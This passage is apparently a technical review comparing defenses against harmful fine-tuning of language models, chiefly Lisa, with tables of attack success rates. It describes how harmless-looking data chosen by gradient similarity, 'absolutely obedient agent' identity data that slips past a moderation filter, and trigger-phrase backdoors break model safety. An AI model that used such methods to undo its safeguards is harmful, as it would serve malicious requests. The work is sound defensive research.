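Some examples weaken a model's safety even though they look harmless, so a filter can't remove them. *What is in Your Safe Data?* (2024) finds them by ranking ordinary examples higher when their training gradients are more like those of harmful examples and less like those of safe ones. Fine-tuning on the 100 highest-ranked examples from Alpaca, a public set of instructions and answers, gave an attack success rate of 66.5%. The rate was 46.6% when the ranking used only similarity to harmful examples.

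Huang and colleagues fine-tuned on a published list of 100 such Alpaca examples. The harmful score rose from 33.9 to 34.6 with plain fine-tuning and from 28.5 to 30.3 with Vaccine, but stayed at 33.9 with Lisa. They describe this as superior defense by Lisa.

The result hardly tests Lisa, because there was almost no damage to prevent. The increase of 0.7 points under plain fine-tuning is about a third of the standard error, so the attack may have had no effect.

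The attack may have failed for several reasons. With the default 20 epochs and batches of five, 100 examples give only 400 training steps, and the learning rate was low. The list was also built from another model's gradients, and the examples that most damage one model may not be the most damaging to another. Finally, the aligned Llama2 had less safety to lose than a well-aligned model. A proper test would first find harmless-looking data that clearly raises the harmful score under plain fine-tuning, then train on the same data with Lisa.

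## Longer training, newer models and rival methods

Huang and colleagues' aligned Llama2-7B was not very safe to begin with. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which Meta released in 2024, starts out much safer, with an attack success rate of only 1.5% on the HEx-PHI prompts that Zhang and colleagues use. Zhang and colleagues ran Lisa on this model, Mistral-7B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, training for up to 20 epochs to see how long the protection lasts.

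### Training on harmful examples alone

In their hardest test, the upload consists of 100 harmful examples and no ordinary data. These are the attack success rates (%):

| Model | Method | Before | 5 epochs | 10 epochs | 20 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Plain fine-tuning | 1.5 | 95.5 | 97.6 | 100.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Mixing | 1.5 | 25.4 | 36.3 | 64.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Lisa | 1.5 | 12.0 | 26.5 | 55.8 |
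| Mistral-7B | Plain fine-tuning | 23.6 | 98.5 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Mistral-7B | Mixing | 23.6 | 32.1 | 43.5 | 70.2 |
| Mistral-7B | Lisa | 23.6 | 18.5 | 29.2 | 48.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Plain fine-tuning | 12.1 | 98.8 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Mixing | 12.1 | 22.8 | 31.9 | 55.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Lisa | 12.1 | 14.2 | 22.8 | 41.3 |

After five epochs, Lisa prevents 89% of the harm that plain fine-tuning adds to Llama and nearly all of the harm it adds to Qwen. Mistral looks slightly safer than before training, but the 5.1-point difference could be due to chance. After 20 epochs, Lisa prevents only 45% of the added harm on Llama and about 67% on Qwen and Mistral.

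Lisa slows the loss of safety but doesn't stop it. Between epochs 5 and 10, the attack success rate climbs by 2.9 points per epoch on Llama and by about 2 on Mistral and Qwen, and it climbs just as fast between epochs 10 and 20. With about 300 test prompts, the standard error of each success rate is at most 3 points, so the trend is real.

The objective explains part of this. In the earlier simplification, where a model either refuses a harmful request or complies, a fully harmful upload trains the model to comply, while the safety data trains it to refuse. If the two losses count equally, the combined loss is lowest when the model complies half the time. If the customer's loss counts nine times as much, as it roughly does at 100/900 without a proximal term, that rate rises to 90%. Longer training therefore brings the model closer to the compliance rate that minimizes the combined loss.

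### Training on harmless data

The objective doesn't reward harmful answers when the upload is harmless, but safety still declines. Zhang and colleagues trained the same models on math problems and on database queries:

| Model | Data | Before (%) | Plain, 20 epochs (%) | Lisa, 5 epochs (%) | Lisa, 20 epochs (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Math | 1.5 | 14.5 | 4.2 | 11.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Queries | 1.5 | 45.0 | 14.8 | 32.4 |
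| Mistral-7B | Math | 23.6 | 42.0 | 20.2 | 33.3 |
| Mistral-7B | Queries | 23.6 | 62.4 | 24.2 | 48.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Math | 12.1 | 31.6 | 11.4 | 23.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Queries | 12.1 | 52.8 | 17.6 | 41.2 |

After 20 epochs, Lisa prevents between 20% and 47% of the added harm, a smaller share than on the purely harmful upload. Twenty epochs with Lisa do about as much damage as 7 to 15 epochs of plain fine-tuning, depending on the model and the task (estimated by interpolating between measurements). A customer using Lisa can train between 1.3 and 2.7 times as long for the same loss of safety.

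That is a modest gain for the customers a provider most wants to serve. A customer who uploads only database queries and trains for 20 epochs with Lisa still receives a Llama model that complies with a third of malicious prompts. If the task needs only a few epochs, capping their number may protect such a customer as well as Lisa does, at no extra cost.

### Task scores and general knowledge

Zhang and colleagues also trained Llama-3.1-8B for five epochs on the math problems with the 100 harmful examples added, which makes the harmful ratio about 1.3%. They tested general knowledge with MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects:

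| Method | Attack success rate (%) | Math accuracy (%) | MMLU (%) | GPU-hours | Safety examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | 97.4 | 84.9 | 69.2 | 1.26 | 0 |
| Mixing | 29.4 | 82.7 | 65.1 | 1.66 | 1,000 |
| Lisa | 12.6 | 83.2 | 66.3 | 1.52 | 500 |
| DeepAlign | 1.5 | 83.6 | 68.8 | 1.98 | 256 |
| Gradient projection | 0.0 | 84.7 | 69.0 | 1.61 | 1 |

DeepAlign focuses on the first tokens of an answer, which usually determine whether the model refuses or complies. Gradient projection is Zhang and colleagues' own method.

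Lisa's drop of 1.7 points in math accuracy is only slightly larger than its standard error. The drop on MMLU is more worrying. The model scores 66.3%, which is 2.9 points below plain fine-tuning and 2.2 points below the model before any training. MMLU has about 14,000 questions, so these differences are unlikely to be due to chance. Huang and colleagues measured accuracy only on the customer's task, so their tests couldn't have revealed this drop.

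### Which version of Lisa did they run?

Zhang and colleagues describe Lisa's proximal term in their text, but their table of objectives omits it. There, Lisa minimizes

α · f(w) + (1 − α) · h(w),

the same formula that they give for mixing. They report no K1, K2 or ρ, so readers can't tell how strong the penalty was, or whether the runs used one at all.

The length of the runs raises a further doubt. Zhang and colleagues use a batch size of 64 in their main experiments. If they also used it for the Lisa runs, 20 epochs on 100 examples take 40 steps, at two steps per epoch. At Huang and colleagues' default of 100/900, a 40-step run would end during the first alignment state. Even if the 40 steps counted only training on customer data, the run would end during the first user state and never alternate. Zhang and colleagues must have used much shorter states, which fits their description of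 Lisa as switching datasets "every few steps". Shorter states also weaken the proximal term at a given ρ.

The proximal term was probably switched on, though the evidence is indirect. Lisa has a lower attack success rate than mixing in every comparison, whereas BSO did worse than mixing on SST2 in Huang and colleagues' tests. Lisa also took 21% longer than plain fine-tuning in the math run, close to the 20% estimated earlier for the 100/900 split (about 11% more steps and 8.3% more time per step). However, different hardware and longer examples could produce the same figure.

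### A second re-test

Goel, Maji and Mazumder (2026), in *Learning to Stay Safe*, trained five models for 20 epochs on 300 harmful examples. Their results for Lisa are worse than Zhang and colleagues'. Every row gives attack success rates on HEx-PHI:

| Re-test | Model | Harmful ratio | Epochs | Plain (%) | Lisa (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B | 1.3% | 5 | 97.4 | 12.6 |
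| Zhang and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B | 100% | 20 | 100.0 | 55.8 |
| Zhang and colleagues | Mistral-7B | 100% | 20 | 100.0 | 48.4 |
| Zhang and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B | 100% | 20 | 100.0 | 41.3 |
| Goel and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B | 100% | 20 | 96.9 | 69.0 |
| Goel and colleagues | Llama-3.2-3B | 100% | 20 | 96.3 | 67.3 |
| Goel and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B | 100% | 20 | 96.9 | 63.2 |
| Goel and colleagues | Qwen2.5-3B | 100% | 20 | 96.9 | 68.2 |
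| Goel and colleagues | Phi-3.5-mini | 100% | 20 | 97.3 | 65.1 |

Lisa's rate differs between the two groups by 13 and 22 points on the two models they both tested. Several differences in the setup could account for this. Goel and colleagues use a batch size of 8, so their runs last about 750 steps instead of 40, and their learning rate is five times as high. They also use HEx-PHI, a set of 300 instructions, for both the harmful training examples and the test. Their models therefore seem to have trained on the test prompts, and a high rate may partly reflect memorized answers. Zhang and colleagues also grade the answers with a purpose-built classifier, while Goel and colleagues use a general language model.

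The two papers' results also differ on whether Lisa or Antidote, which repairs the model after training, is the better defense. Antidote has a slightly higher attack success rate than Lisa in Zhang and colleagues' math run (15.3% against 12.6%), but it does better than Lisa in Goel and colleagues' test on the same model (61.9% against 69.0%).

Neither group reports a search for good Lisa settings. Goel and colleagues write that Lisa needs careful tuning of the penalty and the step split, but their training details list neither. With the default split of 100/900 steps, their runs would end before the first cycle finished. An and colleagues did try three values of ρ for their own comparison, which is the minimum for a fair baseline. Both re-tests appear in papers that propose a competing method, so the researchers had more reason to tune their own method than Lisa. The results are good evidence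 that Lisa can fail under long training, but weaker evidence about how well a tuned version would perform.

### Conflicting gradients and a way around them

Zhang and colleagues attribute the loss of safety to conflict between the safety and task gradients. The conflict is strong on harmful data. On harmless data such as math and database queries, the cosine similarity between the two gradients fluctuates around zero and is often negative, so the damage comes from many small conflicts that accumulate over a long training run.

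A fixed weighting can't remove such a conflict, because it only changes how much each loss counts. In the earlier example with two weights, safety requires w = 0, while training on the customer's task moves both w and v towards 1, and v has no effect on safety. Minimizing α · f + (1 − α) · h gives w = 1 − α. To hold w at 0.001, the provider would need α = 0.999. That would slow all of the customer's training, including the harmless part, so learning v would take about a thousand times as many steps as with the customer's loss alone.

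They also found that the range of α with a good balance varies by task and is much narrower for math than for code, so a weight chosen on one task may fail on another. (Their formula attaches α to the safety loss, but their discussion says that raising α helps the task and harms safety, so one of the two must have it backwards.)

Their remedy, gradient projection, changes the direction of a step:

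1. Compute the task gradient on a batch of customer data.
2. Compute the safety gradient on a single example, a harmful request paired with a refusal.
3. If their dot product is zero or positive, take the ordinary step.
4. If it is negative, find the main directions of the safety gradient in each weight matrix and remove the part of the task gradient that lies in them.

For a weight matrix with task gradient G, step 4 computes G − UUᵀG, where the columns of U are the k most important directions of the safety gradient. In the two-weight example, w and v both start at 0, and the first step moves them to 0.001. After that, the gradients conflict, so projection keeps w at 0.001 while v continues to 1.

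The method is practical because safety gradients are concentrated in a few directions. In Llama, the top ten directions account for 85% of the safety gradient (measured by squared size), compared with 45% for math and 35% for database queries. A single safety example recovers most of the directions found with a full batch. Removing ten directions from a matrix with 4,096 rows removes only 0.24% of an unrelated gradient.

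After five epochs of training on 100 harmful examples, projection kept all three models within half a percentage point of their original attack success rates. When Mistral was trained on harmless math instead, its rate fell from 23.6% to 1.8%. Projection keeps training steps that happen to improve safety and blocks the part of other steps that would damage it. But the tests of math, coding and general knowledge wouldn't show whether a model had started refusing harmless requests, so an attack success rate near zero isn't necessarily ideal.

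The theory supports projection less strongly than these results do. The proof that projection hardly slows the customer's training assumes that the safety directions are random and independent of the task gradient, but the paper's main finding is that the two often oppose each other. The algorithm takes plain gradient steps, while the experiments use AdamW, which rescales each weight's update separately, so a step computed from a projected gradient can still move against safety.

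### Does the diagnosis apply to Lisa?

Lisa's proximal term pulls the weights back towards an anchor that moves at every switch, so Lisa isn't a fixed weighted sum. The measurements of conflict used the gradients of each dataset and were not taken inside Lisa's alternating states, so they don't show whether Lisa avoids the problem.

The mechanics suggest that it doesn't. The penalty is zero at the start of each user state, so Lisa then applies the customer's gradient unchanged, including any part that conflicts with safety. Once the anchor has moved to the new weights, only the next alignment state can reverse the damage.

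In the one-weight example, with ρ = 100 and the 100/900 split, the delivered weight is 0.05 after 5 cycles, 0.09 after 10, 0.165 after 20 and 0.28 after 40. It rises slowly towards 0.50, where the two losses balance. A larger ρ slows the rise, but at this split no value of ρ holds the weight below 0.5 indefinitely.

So the diagnosis applies to Lisa, except that Lisa's effective weighting depends on K1, K2 and ρ instead of a single α. In the long run, Lisa still settles on a compromise between the losses. The steady rise in Zhang and colleagues' attack success rates looks like the early part of a slow drift toward that compromise. The missing settings make this hard to confirm, but a sweep of ρ at 5, 20 and 40 epochs would test it directly.

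A provider could also combine the two methods by projecting out conflicts during Lisa's user states. The alignment states would then have less damage to repair, and a smaller K1 might be enough.

### Risk-adaptive regularization

Goel and colleagues replace the fixed schedule with a penalty that depends on each batch. The penalty measures how far the model's output probabilities have moved from those of the original aligned model. Its weight ranges from 0.1 to 0.9 depending on a risk score between 0 and 1, and the loss on customer data gets the remaining weight. The score comes either from a separate language model that judges answers or from a simple classifier applied to the aligned model's internal activations before that model generates any text. After 20 epochs on harmful data, the attack success rate is between 1.7% and 9.1%, compared with 63% to 69% for Lisa.

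Much of that advantage may come from the fixed reference model rather than the adaptive weight. Constrained SFT, a non-adaptive method that also compares the model with the original aligned one, scores between 4.3% and 14.0% in the same test. When every example is harmful, an adaptive weight has little to adapt to. The adaptive method can also need a lot of storage, because Goel and colleagues save the reference model's outputs in advance, which takes about 74 GB for 300 long examples. An upload of 5,000 examples of the same length would need about 1.2 TB, unless the provider compressed the outputs or ran the reference model again at each step.

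### Constraints on safety-related tokens

Wang and colleagues identified the 50 tokens that aligned Qwen relies on to refuse. During fine-tuning, they penalize the model for changing its relative confidence in those tokens and leave the others mostly unconstrained. With Qwen2.5-7B, 5,000 SST2 examples and a harmful ratio of 10%, this cut the attack success rate on the HarmBench prompts from 95.0% to 20.5% but also lowered accuracy from 95.9% to 92.8%.

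In Wang and colleagues' ablation on news classification, the protection came mainly from changing the reference model's input rather than from the choice of tokens. Restricting the penalty to the 50 tokens lowered the attack success rate only from 73.0% to 69.0%, and weighting the tokens by importance brought it to 51.5%. The largest drop, to 10.5%, came from also giving the reference model the answer without the harmful prompt, which kept the prompt from distorting its probabilities. The paper discusses Lisa but doesn't use it as a baseline, so these figures don't show which method is better.

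Results for constrained SFT show why attack success rates are hard to compare across papers. Wang and colleagues also tested this method on Llama-3.1-8B, and measured a rate of 78.5% on HarmBench after three epochs on math data with 10% harmful examples. Goel and colleagues measured 4.3% for the same method and model on HEx-PHI, after 20 epochs on purely harmful data. Different prompts and graders explain some of the gap. Wang and colleagues also used LoRA throughout, while Goel and colleagues used full fine-tuning for this baseline.

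### Filtering by estimated harm

*GradShield* (Hu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) filters the customer's upload using the same dot product that explains the damage. It estimates whether a training step on each example would lower a safety score, which measures how strongly the model prefers to start its answer to a harmful request with "I" (as in a refusal) rather than "Sure". The method first trains on the full upload and tests the model. If the model fails, the method removes the examples estimated to lower the score most and trains again. On Llama-3.1-8B with 1,000 examples, this cut the attack success rate from 95% to 1% when 10% of the examples were harmful. When 50% were harmful, it took two rounds of filtering to reach 1%, and when 90% were harmful, two rounds left the rate at 25%.

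Scoring the examples takes about as much compute as one epoch of training, and each failed test adds another fine-tuning run. But most uploads should pass the first test, so honest customers would rarely cause extra runs. The method also catches examples that content filters miss. Training on ordinary data plus 100 examples that teach the model to call itself an absolutely obedient agent raised the attack success rate to 75%. Filtering the data with OpenAI's moderation filter reduced this to 29%, and filtering it with Hu and colleagues' score reduced it to 1%. Filtering doesn't change the training loop, so a provider could run Lisa on the remaining data.

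### Conditions these experiments leave out

Both re-tests start with instruction-tuned models from major developers, whose safety training usually includes people's preferences between answers as well as written examples. These models are closer to ones aligned by reinforcement learning than those Huang and colleagues tested. But during its alignment states, Lisa still trains the model on a single written answer to each prompt. Neither re-test examines whether training on these answers preserves behavior learned from rewards or replaces it with a narrower habit of refusing.

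Reinforcement fine-tuning by customers is another gap. AWS and Microsoft offer fine-tuning on graded answers. The customer's upload needn't contain desired answers, and harm could come from the grading instead. A provider could alternate this training with safety examples, but it would have to re-examine the loss h, the proximal term and the useful values of K1 and K2.

HEx-PHI also tests written answers to direct requests. An agent that sends emails or runs code can do harm through a series of actions that are each ordinary, and its behavior with tools might get worse even while it keeps refusing harmful questions in conversation. Checking an agent's safety requires testing what it does over a whole task. Writing safety examples for its alignment states probably requires such tests too.

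Backdoors are even harder to defend against. Goel and colleagues trained models to refuse harmful requests unless a secret phrase appeared. After plain fine-tuning, attacks on Llama-3.1-8B succeeded 4.7% of the time without the phrase and 91.7% with it. Their table for this attack doesn't include Lisa, but there is reason to expect it to struggle, because safety examples without the phrase do little to remove the phrase's effect, and the model would appear safe in tests at the switching checkpoints.

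The models in both re-tests have at most 8 billion weights. Larger models may learn a customer's task with smaller changes, which would help Lisa, but they may also need fewer harmful examples to learn to comply with harmful requests.
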